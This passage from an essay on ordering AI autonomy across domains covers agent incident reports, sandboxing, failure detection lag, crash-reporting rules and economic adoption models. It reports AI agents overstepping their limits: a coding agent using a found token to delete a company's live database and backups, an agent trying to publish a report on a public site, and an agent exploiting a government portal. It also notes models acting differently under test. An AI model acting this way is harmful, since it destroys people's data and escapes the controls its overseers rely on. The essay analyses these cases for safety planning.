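In a more serious case in April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS makes the software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking their vehicles. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

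PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider that held data deleted through its website for 48 hours in case a customer changed their mind. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's machine and sent the deletion command to Railway's programming interface instead of using the website. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the interface carried out deletions at once because automated scripts had always relied on it to execute their commands.

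Railway had the right safeguard, but not where an agent would need it. Companies often build undo functions for people who might click the wrong button, but not for scripts, which programmers are supposed to have tested. An agent issues commands as a script does, but it can make the same unplanned mistakes as a person at a screen. Any test of whether an agent's actions can be undone therefore has to issue commands the same way the agent does.

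Railway had a warning before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a database through the same interface on April 13. An employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The PocketOS case followed less than two weeks later, and Railway (2026) then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

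Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the provider recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full. By then the founder had been through 30 hours of chaos, and his customers had lost time that restoring the data could not recover.

Other cases in 2026 ended in different ways:

- In July an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported.
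- In September Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The user had told it to change only a test copy.
- In October an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes. Months of work were lost.
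- In November Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes after he asked it to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he got them back from Dropbox, an online storage service.

These stories became public because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often agents delete data. They are more useful for comparing what happened afterwards. The professor happened to store his files in Dropbox, and Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's record of earlier versions, which the agent could not reach. PocketOS also had backups, but a single command could delete them along with the original data.

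How reliably a backup works can matter more than whether one exists. Suppose that restoring a database costs $5,000 in lost business and losing it for good costs $500,000. If restoration works 99% of the time, each deletion costs about $10,000 on average. If it works 90% of the time, the average is about $54,500. A company can estimate its own success rate by practicing restorations and counting how many fail.

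### Sandboxes

A sandbox is the software equivalent of a fence around a mine. Unlike a haul truck, though, a software agent may try other routes when the first one fails, and some of these lead outside the sandbox.

Usually the agent is only trying to finish its task. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check stopped it. Publication would have been very hard to undo, since anyone could have copied the report before it was removed. The agent in the PocketOS case likewise used a token it happened to find.

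Even a low rate of such behavior adds up for an agent that works all day. If, hypothetically, an agent reached outside its sandbox in 1% of jobs, there would be about ten breaches in 1,000 jobs. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor, so a company needs to test it again with each new model.

The strongest barriers do not depend on the agent's cooperation. IMDA advises companies to take a tool away from an agent instead of telling the agent not to use it. In the September deletion, according to Cross, a link in the Windows file system connected the test copy to the real project, and the agent misread the boundary between them. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the real files, the mistake would have produced an error message. The drug company MSD, another of the framework's case studies, applies a similar limit to agents that come with other firms'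 software. By default, each agent can act only within its vendor's own product.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Engineers in a hurry will be tempted to grant broad access instead, so any plan that relies on a sandbox should account for the work of maintaining it.

A sandbox works best for writing and testing code, since an agent can do both without touching live systems. It offers much less protection once the agent has to release that code to the servers customers use. A company can let an agent do everything before the release and leave the release itself to an engineer, which is roughly what Dayos did.

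## Should autonomy go first where failures are easy to see?

The fourth rule would give autonomy first to work in which people notice failures quickly, because nobody can undo a mistake they haven't noticed. Jason Lemkin got his database back partly because its disappearance was obvious. If the agent had changed one phone number a day, it might have continued for months, and by then newer backups could have replaced the good ones.

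People can stop a visible failure sooner, so it does less harm. Engineers can also look for its cause, so the next version should fail less often. A silent failure keeps doing damage while the records look clean, which encourages the operator to give the system more work.

### The cost of noticing late

Suppose a fault causes one error a day and each error costs 1 unit. If staff find the fault after one day, it has cost 1 unit. If they find it after 200 days, it has cost 200. The system is equally faulty in both cases, so testing it before launch would not reveal the difference. For a steady fault,

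harm before correction = errors per day × detection lag × harm per error

The detection lag depends on how much of the work people check and how well they recognize errors. If a reviewer looks at a random share *p* of the output and recognizes a share *q* of the errors there, the fault will have caused 1/(*p* × *q*) errors on average by the time the reviewer catches one. For example, a reviewer who checks 5% of the work and recognizes every error will catch the fault after about 20 errors. If the reviewer recognizes only one error in ten, the average rises to 200. Hiring more reviewers helps little if none of them can recognize errors.

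Some faults take more work to correct the longer they remain. A wrong tax code in a payroll system affects each month's payslips and then the annual return, so correcting it after a year takes more than twelve times as much work as correcting it after a month.

However, quick detection can only prevent repeat failures. When a driverless truck hits a car, everyone notices at once, but the people in the car are already hurt. The rule therefore works best for faults that do a little harm many times. A large fleet can also repeat a failure before anyone reacts. If 1,000 taxis share a fault and each drives 150 miles a day, a one-day delay in responding adds 150,000 miles of exposure.

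### Why rare failures teach slowly

Engineers cannot study failures that have not happened yet, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would make such a run only 5% likely:

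(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that has processed 300 invoices without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives

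*n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death would not prove that the cars were worse than human drivers, but it would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Some of the comparisons that Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles.

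Researchers concluded that companies could not prove their self-driving cars safe by test-driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were already on the road. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo has since passed 100 million, so measuring safety from miles driven, which looked hopeless in 2016, is becoming practical for taxis. It is still far off for trucks such as Aurora's, which had driven only 440,000 miles by June 2026.

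The calculation also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini wrote in a message that Jones quoted on a mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). Driverless cars do not stay the same for 275 million miles, because companies update their software and send them onto new roads. Fixing a fault after every crash improves the cars but makes the miles already driven weaker evidence of their safety. The problem is worse for software agents, since a company may replace the underlying model several times a year.

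### What do near misses add?

Less serious events are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The US had about 77 reported road injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, about 70 times the death rate. By the same formula, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet injured people no more often than human drivers did. Near misses are even more common, and a change in their rate might be detectable within days in a large fleet's data.

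Using minor events to predict deaths assumes that the ratio between them stays the same, and automation can change it. At the Jimblebar mine, 24% of the recorded incidents with staffed trucks were injuries to the driver. Applying that ratio to the 432 incidents with driverless trucks would predict about 104 injuries, but the study lists three. A ratio taken from human drivers would instead underestimate deaths for a car that avoided nearly all parking scrapes but sometimes failed to detect a stationary trailer at 65 mph.

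Near misses are also hard to count. A car that brakes hard may have nearly caused a crash or sensibly avoided one, and if regulators judged a company by how often its cars braked hard, it might adjust them to brake less. Near misses that people have to report can go unrecorded. In 2018, a pickup driver passed within ten meters of a turning mine truck and told nobody. A falling count can therefore mean that the work has become safer or that staff have stopped reporting.

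These problems matter less when engineers use near misses to find faults rather than to estimate rates. At an Australian mine, two workers escaped when stopped trucks restarted. The hazard could have killed them, and anyone could tell it needed fixing without knowing how often it occurred.

### Failures that stay hidden

The lags below are rough judgments, but the differences between them are large.

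| Work | Failure | Who is likely to notice | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision | Everyone present | Seconds |
| Writing code | Program stops or gives a wrong result | An engineer, if a test covers it | Minutes |
| Writing code | Security flaw | An attacker or a security researcher | Months or years |
| Bookkeeping | Wrong entry | An auditor | Until the next audit |
| Screening job or loan applicants | Unfair rejections | Someone who compares groups | Months or longer |
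| Giving advice | Plausible but poor recommendation | Often nobody | Unknown |

Writing code appears twice because tests catch some failures much better than others. A test checks whether a program does what its author intended. A program with a security flaw usually passes because it does everything its users want, even though it also does something that only an attacker would try. If one agent writes both the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

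Poor advice is harder to detect because the person who takes it never sees what would have happened otherwise. If a chatbot tells someone to wait before seeing a doctor, that person may learn months later that the illness has spread, and may not connect the delay with the conversation. Many people who receive the same advice will recover anyway and think the advice was good.

Bias does not show in any single decision, since almost every rejected applicant has some weakness that could explain the rejection. Even a small bias takes many decisions to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a lender's system approves 50% of one group and 45% of another that is equally creditworthy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the lender would need about 1,600 applications from each group. At ten a day from each, that would take more than five months, and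 a lender that does not record which group applicants belong to would never detect it.

Even a failure that is easy to see can have a cause that was hidden until then. A driverless train in Yokohama, for example, ran normally with a broken cable before it reversed into the buffer.

Operators can estimate how many errors their reviewers miss by planting some. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 40 real errors, of which 28 got through. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' approval requests. Tests of the agents themselves can be harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently in it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) deals with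 the broader difficulty of oversight.

### When the visible failures are the violent ones

Failures are often easy to see because they hurt someone. Taken literally, the fourth rule would mean allowing self-driving trucks on the motorway before allowing an agent to keep accounts, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong ledger entry.

In an invented example, a truck crash causes 10,000 units of harm and everyone notices it immediately. A bookkeeping fault causes 1 unit of harm a day and goes unnoticed for 200 days, causing 200 units in total. The fault would have to stay hidden for more than 27 years to do as much harm as the crash. A planner comparing domains therefore has to multiply detection lag by the failure rate and the harm per failure. Detection lag alone is a fair guide only among jobs whose failures are about equally common and harmful, such as two kinds of clerical work.

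Work in which failures can be both severe and hard to notice is a poor candidate for early autonomy. A system that reads medical scans without a doctor might miss a tumor in one of every thousand patients, and the hospital would learn of the mistake only when that patient returned with symptoms.

Visible failures also attract more public attention. RAND warned in its essay that the backlash from a crash could stop the driverless car industry. A thousand slightly unfair loan decisions are unlikely to provoke a similar reaction, so a government that responds mainly to public anger will supervise driverless taxis closely and may neglect automated lending.

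### Who has to report a crash?

A crash that is obvious to people at the scene can remain unknown to regulators and other companies. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version took effect in June 2025. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and sought approval for another three years. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

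The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone was killed or sent to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For vehicles at Level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes of these vehicles monthly, such as those that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage. Level 2 cars, whose drivers must supervise, are exempt from the monthly reports and, since 2025, from reports of crashes whose only consequence was towing. Consumer Reports criticized the 2025 change and wanted NHTSA to strengthen the program instead.

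NHTSA decided against requiring reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. An incident also counts as a crash only if it involves physical contact, though not necessarily with the automated vehicle. Companies therefore need not report a taxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine if nobody hits anything. NHTSA is investigating Waymo's school-bus fix because reports of violations continued after it, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The agency's head also complained of a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA also uses complaints and news reports, which helps it find problems of this kind.

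Crash reports are hard to use for ranking domains because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive. NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports a year on vehicles at Level 3 and above and 3,704 on Level 2 cars, even though millions of cars have Level 2 systems and there are only thousands of robotaxis. This is partly because a robotaxi drives itself all day and its company records nearly everything. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company with good data can therefore look more dangerous than one that knows little about its own cars. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system and does not intend it for comparing technologies.

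The public often cannot learn why a crash happened, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also reported that redactions limited what outsiders could learn. NHTSA can read the full reports, so it can still order a recall, but engineers at other companies cannot check whether their own cars have the same fault.

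Western Australia's mine regulator does more to spread the lessons. Its notices on the water-cart collision and the restarting trucks explain what went wrong, even though nobody was hurt in the second case, so other mines could change their procedures before having accidents of their own. But most driverless haul trucks are now in China, and the industry is learning mainly from the minority in Australia.

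Much of the public record on AI incidents comes from the news. The OECD's monitor, for example, collects incidents automatically from news sources around the world, according to the AI Incident Database. Such a collection will include a deleted television show but probably miss a year of slightly wrong invoices, so it is better evidence of which failures journalists hear about than of which are common.

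### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent found a flaw in the statistics website that let it run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file.

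Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
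| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

Australians heard about the breach at the prime minister's press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, not any individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). A government taskforce is examining whether the agent's actions were illegal and whether the law needs to change.

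Nobody reacted quickly, so the harm was small because of what the portal contained. More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, even though the company had logs of what the agent had done. The team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The logs therefore made the failure observable only once someone searched them. The flaw in the portal was also a silent failure. Services Australia appears to have learned of it only from OpenAI's email, and until then anyone else who found it could have used it.

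OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for a daily check. A direct contact between the company and the agency would have avoided that delay. A five-day reporting deadline, like the one for serious crashes in the United States, would have required OpenAI to tell the agency by August 17, 24 days earlier than it did. But that deadline would start only when OpenAI learned of the failure, so it would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to learn of it. To learn of it sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent's actions as the agent worked.

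## Which order gives the least accumulated harm?

Under the rules so far, each domain's rank depends only on what happens inside it. But engineers can learn from failures in one domain how to make the next one safer. The order with the least accumulated harm therefore depends on how much engineers can learn from each domain as well as how dangerous it is. They may learn very little from a domain that is safe because little happens there.

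### A rule for two domains

Suppose a planner can open one domain this year and will have both open next year. At today's failure rates, domain A would cause harm *a* a year and domain B would cause *b*. A year in A cuts later failure rates everywhere by a fraction *p*, and a year in B cuts them by *q*. The accumulated harm over the two years is

A first: *a* + (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*)

B first: *b* + (1 − *q*)(*a* + *b*)

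Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when

*a* − *b* < (*p* − *q*)(*a* + *b*)

The left side is the extra harm in the first year from starting with A instead of B. The right side is the harm avoided in the second year because A is more informative. If both domains are equally informative, the right side is zero and the safer domain goes first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that autonomous AI causes 2 units of harm a year in a mine and 5 in motorway trucks, and that it runs in one domain for the first year and both in the second. If a year in either domain cuts failure rates in both by 30%, starting with the mine causes 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.9 units of harm and starting with the trucks causes 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 9.9. If a year in the mine cuts failure rates by only 10% and a year with the trucks cuts them by 60%, the totals are 8.3 for starting with the mine and 7.8 for starting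 with the trucks. Starting with the trucks causes less harm only if the percentage cut in failure rates is more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points, larger than the cut from starting with the mine.

If engineers learn the lesson from each domain in its first year, we need to compare only the first two years. By the third year they have learned from both domains, so failure rates are the same whichever came first.

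The rule treats learning as equally useful everywhere, although experience in a mine carries over only partly to a motorway. A planner can correct for this by setting *p* to the average reduction in failure rate across both domains, weighted by their harm. If a year in the mine halved the mine's failure rate but cut the motorway's by only 5%, *p* would be (0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 5)/7, or about 18%. This is well below the mine's 50% because most of the remaining harm is on the motorway.

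The rule also leaves out the harm that people would cause in whichever domain stays closed to AI. To include it, the planner subtracts the human harm in each domain from *a* and *b* on the left side of the rule, but not on the right. If each new system were as safe as the people it replaced, the left side would be zero, and the planner should start with the domain where there is more to learn. A planner who counts only the harm from machines will therefore put too much weight on starting in a safe domain.

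Growth has a similar effect. The term (*a* + *b*) on the right is the harm that both domains would cause in the second year without any learning. If the truck fleet grew tenfold by then, that harm would be 2 + 50 = 52 units instead of 7, and lessons from the trucks would need to cut it by only about 6 percentage points more than lessons from the mine to justify starting with trucks. The calculation assumes that the fleet grows on schedule whatever the first year reveals, but a regulator could prevent that growth.

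### Adding a small pilot

The planner can also open the whole mine along with a truck pilot a tenth the size of the full fleet. If the two together halve failure rates, the harm is 2 + 0.5 units in the first year and 0.5 × 7 in the second, for a total of 6.0. This is less than the harm from the mine alone (8.3) or the full truck fleet (7.8).

The result depends on the pilot providing far more than a proportional share of the learning. In the example, a full fleet cut failure rates by 60%, and a pilot a tenth as large achieved most of that reduction. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a milder version of this assumption. In its model, the chance that a test reveals anything rises less than proportionally with the number of users. If it rose with the square root, for example, a test on a tenth of the users would be 32% as likely to reveal anything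 as a full release.

The table applies different assumptions to the truck pilot, keeping the mine's contribution at 10%.

| How the pilot's lessons depend on its size | Cut in failure rates from mine and pilot | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 15% | 8.4 |
| With the square root of size | 27% | 7.6 |
| As in the example above | 50% | 6.0 |

The pilot would be slightly better than either order if lessons grew with the square root of its size, but slightly worse than leaving the trucks out for a year if lessons grew in proportion to its size.

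Which row is realistic depends on how often the fault appears. A fault that appears every thousand miles will show up in five trucks within days, and forty-five more trucks would add little. For a fault that appears once in ten million miles, fleet size matters much more, and a small pilot will probably miss it. If each truck drove 100,000 miles a year, five trucks would have about a 5% chance of encountering the fault in a year, and fifty trucks about 39%.

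A pilot also has to resemble the full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if it builds skills that carry over to the full system and are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works at a venture capital firm and measures profit rather than harm, but the condition applies to safety too. A pilot of five trucks, each followed by a mechanic, would teach a company little about running five hundred trucks with one mechanic per depot.

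Guerreiro and colleagues use their model to argue for a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to general release or must be tested on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to allow wider release or withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this kind.

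They prefer this rule to taxing expected or actual harm, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. Suppose a system might do $100 million of damage, which the developer would have to pay for. If the regulator thinks the chance is 10%, it expects the developer to act as if facing a $10 million cost. But a developer who thinks the chance is 1% will act as if facing a $1 million cost, and may release the system untested. The two-stage rule avoids this problem, but it needs a regulator who can interpret the test and is willing to withdraw a product that already has users.

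### When nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous

The two-domain rule assumes that the planner can estimate *a* and *b*, but nobody may know whether a new general technology will cause serious harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; revised 2024) analyzes how quickly an economy should adopt such a technology and which sectors should adopt it first.

In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage. Some of these sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others can't.

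| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the slower-growth case |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | How productive the new technology is in a sector | 1 |
| *r* | Quality of the old technology divided by that of the new | 1 at first, then falling by about 0.6% a year |
| *δ* | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's quality | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| *η* | Chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
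| *μ* | Believed chance that there is a disaster ahead | 20% at first |
| *λ* | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 0.05, or 20 years on average |
| *ρ* | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | 4% |
| *g*ₒ, *g*ₙ | Yearly growth of the old and new technologies | 2% and 2.6% |

Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology when

*α* − *r* > *μλη* × [*r*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

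The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, *μλη* is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The terms in brackets are what it would then lose, which is all future output of the old technology plus all future damage in excess of what the new technology produces. The condition holds where damage is at least as large as output (*δ* ≥ *α*), so that everyone who can switch back does.

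If *α* and *η* are the same in every sector, only damage separates them. The planner should then admit every sector whose *δ* is below a threshold *L*:

*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(*α* − *r*)/(*μλη*) − *r*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ)]

The threshold rises over time for two reasons. The new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, and the planner becomes less worried about a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the second process as "no news is good news". If a disaster were coming, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through the first 20 years without it. If none were coming, the chance would be 100%. After 20 quiet years, the believed chance of a disaster therefore falls from 20% to

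(0.2 × 0.37)/(0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8.4%

By year 30 it is down to 5.3%, and the old technology is 0.835 times as good as the new. Putting these values into the formula gives

*L* = 1 + 0.014 × [0.165/0.00132 − 0.835/0.02] ≈ 2.16

Damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5, so the sectors below the threshold make up (2.16 − 1)/4, or about 29% of the economy. The table repeats the calculation for other years. Its last column uses the paper's faster case, in which the new technology grows by 3.8% a year.

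| Year | Believed chance of disaster | *L*, slower growth | Sectors adopting, slower growth | Sectors adopting, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 1.13 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 2.16 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 4.10 | 78% | 30% |

In the slower case, no sector adopts for about 18 years, which means 2041 for a planner who started in 2023, and the last sector adopts around year 43. The faster technology gets an earlier start but then spreads more slowly, even though it is more useful, because damage grows with the technology's quality. A short delay sacrifices little compared with the huge later benefits, while being stuck with a harmful version becomes much worse.

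These dates depend on numbers that nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they have no data on how many sectors would be stuck. The results also depend heavily on the assumption about damage. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the exercise with damages that stay fixed as the technology improves. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth speeds it up further. Fixed damages might suit a driverless truck, since better software does not make it hit harder. Damages that grow with quality are more plausible for an AI that people use to write malicious software.

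The order is more robust than the dates. As long as sectors differ only in damage, the least harmful go first and the most harmful last, however fast the technology grows. But this result depends partly on the assumption that society learns at the same rate whichever sectors adopt (*p* = *q* in the two-domain rule). The model therefore cannot show whether a dangerous domain should go first because society would learn more from it.

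### The four rules in the model

Three of the four rules correspond to terms in the adoption condition. A worker shortage makes the new technology more valuable compared with what the sector can do without it, which amounts to a higher *α*. Containment lowers the damage *δ*. Reversibility lowers *η*, the chance of being stuck, which is how option value enters the model.

We can compare their effects by starting with a sector that has damage of 4 in the slower-growth case and changing one number at a time. The changes are invented, and the years are approximate.

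| Change | Year in which the sector should adopt |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Scarcity raises *α* from 1 to 1.2 | 28 |
| Containment halves *δ* from 4 to 2 | 29 |
| Reversibility halves *η* from 0.5 to 0.25 | 30 |

A 20% gain in productivity brings adoption forward about as much as halving the damage, because the planner here maximizes output minus damage. A planner who wanted only to minimize harm would ignore *α*, except where a shortage of workers is itself dangerous. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that scarcity does little to rank domains by safety.

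Reversibility here means only that a sector can withdraw the technology after the disaster. Keeping the old staff makes this easier, so it lowers *η*. The ability to repair single mistakes would belong in *δ*, which good backups lower.

The model leaves out observability. It assumes that everyone sees a disaster when it happens and that nobody can find out sooner by watching more closely. When failures can stay hidden, a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety. If society would notice only half of all disasters, 20 quiet years should lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to only about 15%, instead of 8.4%. A planner who assumed that every disaster would be noticed would open dangerous sectors too soon.

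Some of the other assumptions are easier to relax. The results also hold if each sector faces its own disaster, provided the estimated probability of each one falls in the same way. Where damage is smaller than output, the sector would eventually use the technology even after a disaster, and faster growth then favors earlier adoption. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large justifies a longer wait. The planner is also risk-neutral, so a more cautious society might wait even longer.

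### What companies would choose

A company that decides for itself when to adopt weighs only the damage it expects to bear, so it adopts too early. In one example, a company's private damage is the square root of the damage to society. A sector that would do damage of 4 bears only 2, and it adopts around year 29 instead of year 40. The last sector adopts around year 31 instead of year 43.

In that example the sectors still adopt in the right order, because those that do more damage to society also suffer more themselves. But the order can reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media, where AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose a platform does damage of 5 but bears only 1.2, and a payroll company does damage of 1.5 and bears all of it. A planner would let the payroll company adopt around year 24 and the platform around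 year 43. Without the planner, the platform would adopt around year 21, before the payroll company.

A uniform tax on using the technology would not correct this. It would delay both companies, but the platform would still adopt first because it has less to lose. The tax can produce the best outcome only if the companies would already adopt in the right order. Acemoglu and Lensman show in the appendix that if the order is exactly backwards, the best uniform tax keeps everyone out until a certain date and then lets everyone in at once.

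A separate tax for each sector would work. It would be proportional to *η*(*δ* − *γ*), where *γ* is the private damage, so the payroll company would pay nothing and the platform would pay a lot. But the regulator would need to know the social and private damage in every sector, including sectors where nobody has used the technology yet.

The alternative requires less information. The regulator lets sectors below some level of damage adopt AI freely and closes the rest until a set date. The paper's term for this is a "regulatory sandbox", although it is closer to a list of permitted uses than to a software sandbox. As long as companies bear less than the full damage, at least one such restriction does better than no regulation. Combining it with a uniform tax is generally better still, because the restriction can change the order of adoption and the tax can slow adoption in the open sectors.

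How well such a list works depends on its categories. If "trucking" counted as one sector, a regulator would have to allow autonomous trucks on motorways as well as in mines, or ban them from both. Restricting the technology by domain, as the term is used here, avoids this problem but gives the regulator many more cases to assess.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn about harms by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only if people use the technology. Changing this assumption leads to very different advice. *Economic Policy* published the final article in 2025.

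His model has two periods. In the first, the planner adopts the technology in a share *x* of the economy. If the technology is harmful, the planner has a chance *x* of finding out before the second period, and so learns nothing without some adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and does damage of 40 if the technology is harmful, and the planner does not discount the second period. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10/40, or 25%. If the chance is 35%, full adoption has an expected loss of 4 in the first period (10 − 0.35 × 40 = −4). But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the planner can continue in the second period only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. The total is 2.5, which is better than never adopting.

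In this case the planner should adopt if the chance of harm is below 40%. In general, with no discounting, the limit is 2*b*/(*b* + *d*), where *b* is the benefit and *d* is the damage. The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign used here follows from the draft's own payoffs.

The advice changes if adoption is irreversible, because the planner wants to learn from early use but has to live with whatever it has already adopted. In the example, at a 20% chance of harm, the planner should first adopt in two thirds of the economy. A planner who could not learn would adopt everywhere, so here the prospect of learning slows adoption. At a 28% chance, a planner who could not learn would not adopt at all, but one who can learn should adopt in about 43% of the economy. Gans summarizes the pattern as follows, where an optimist is a planner who would adopt even without learning:

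| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| By waiting or testing in a lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The table helps explain why a planner might treat coding agents and medical records differently. Early use makes sense for coding agents because code in a test copy is easy to restore and many of an agent's mistakes appear only when it works on real projects. A leaked medical record can't be made private again, and engineers can test for many of the leaks with invented patients before putting real data at risk, so it makes sense to do that testing first.

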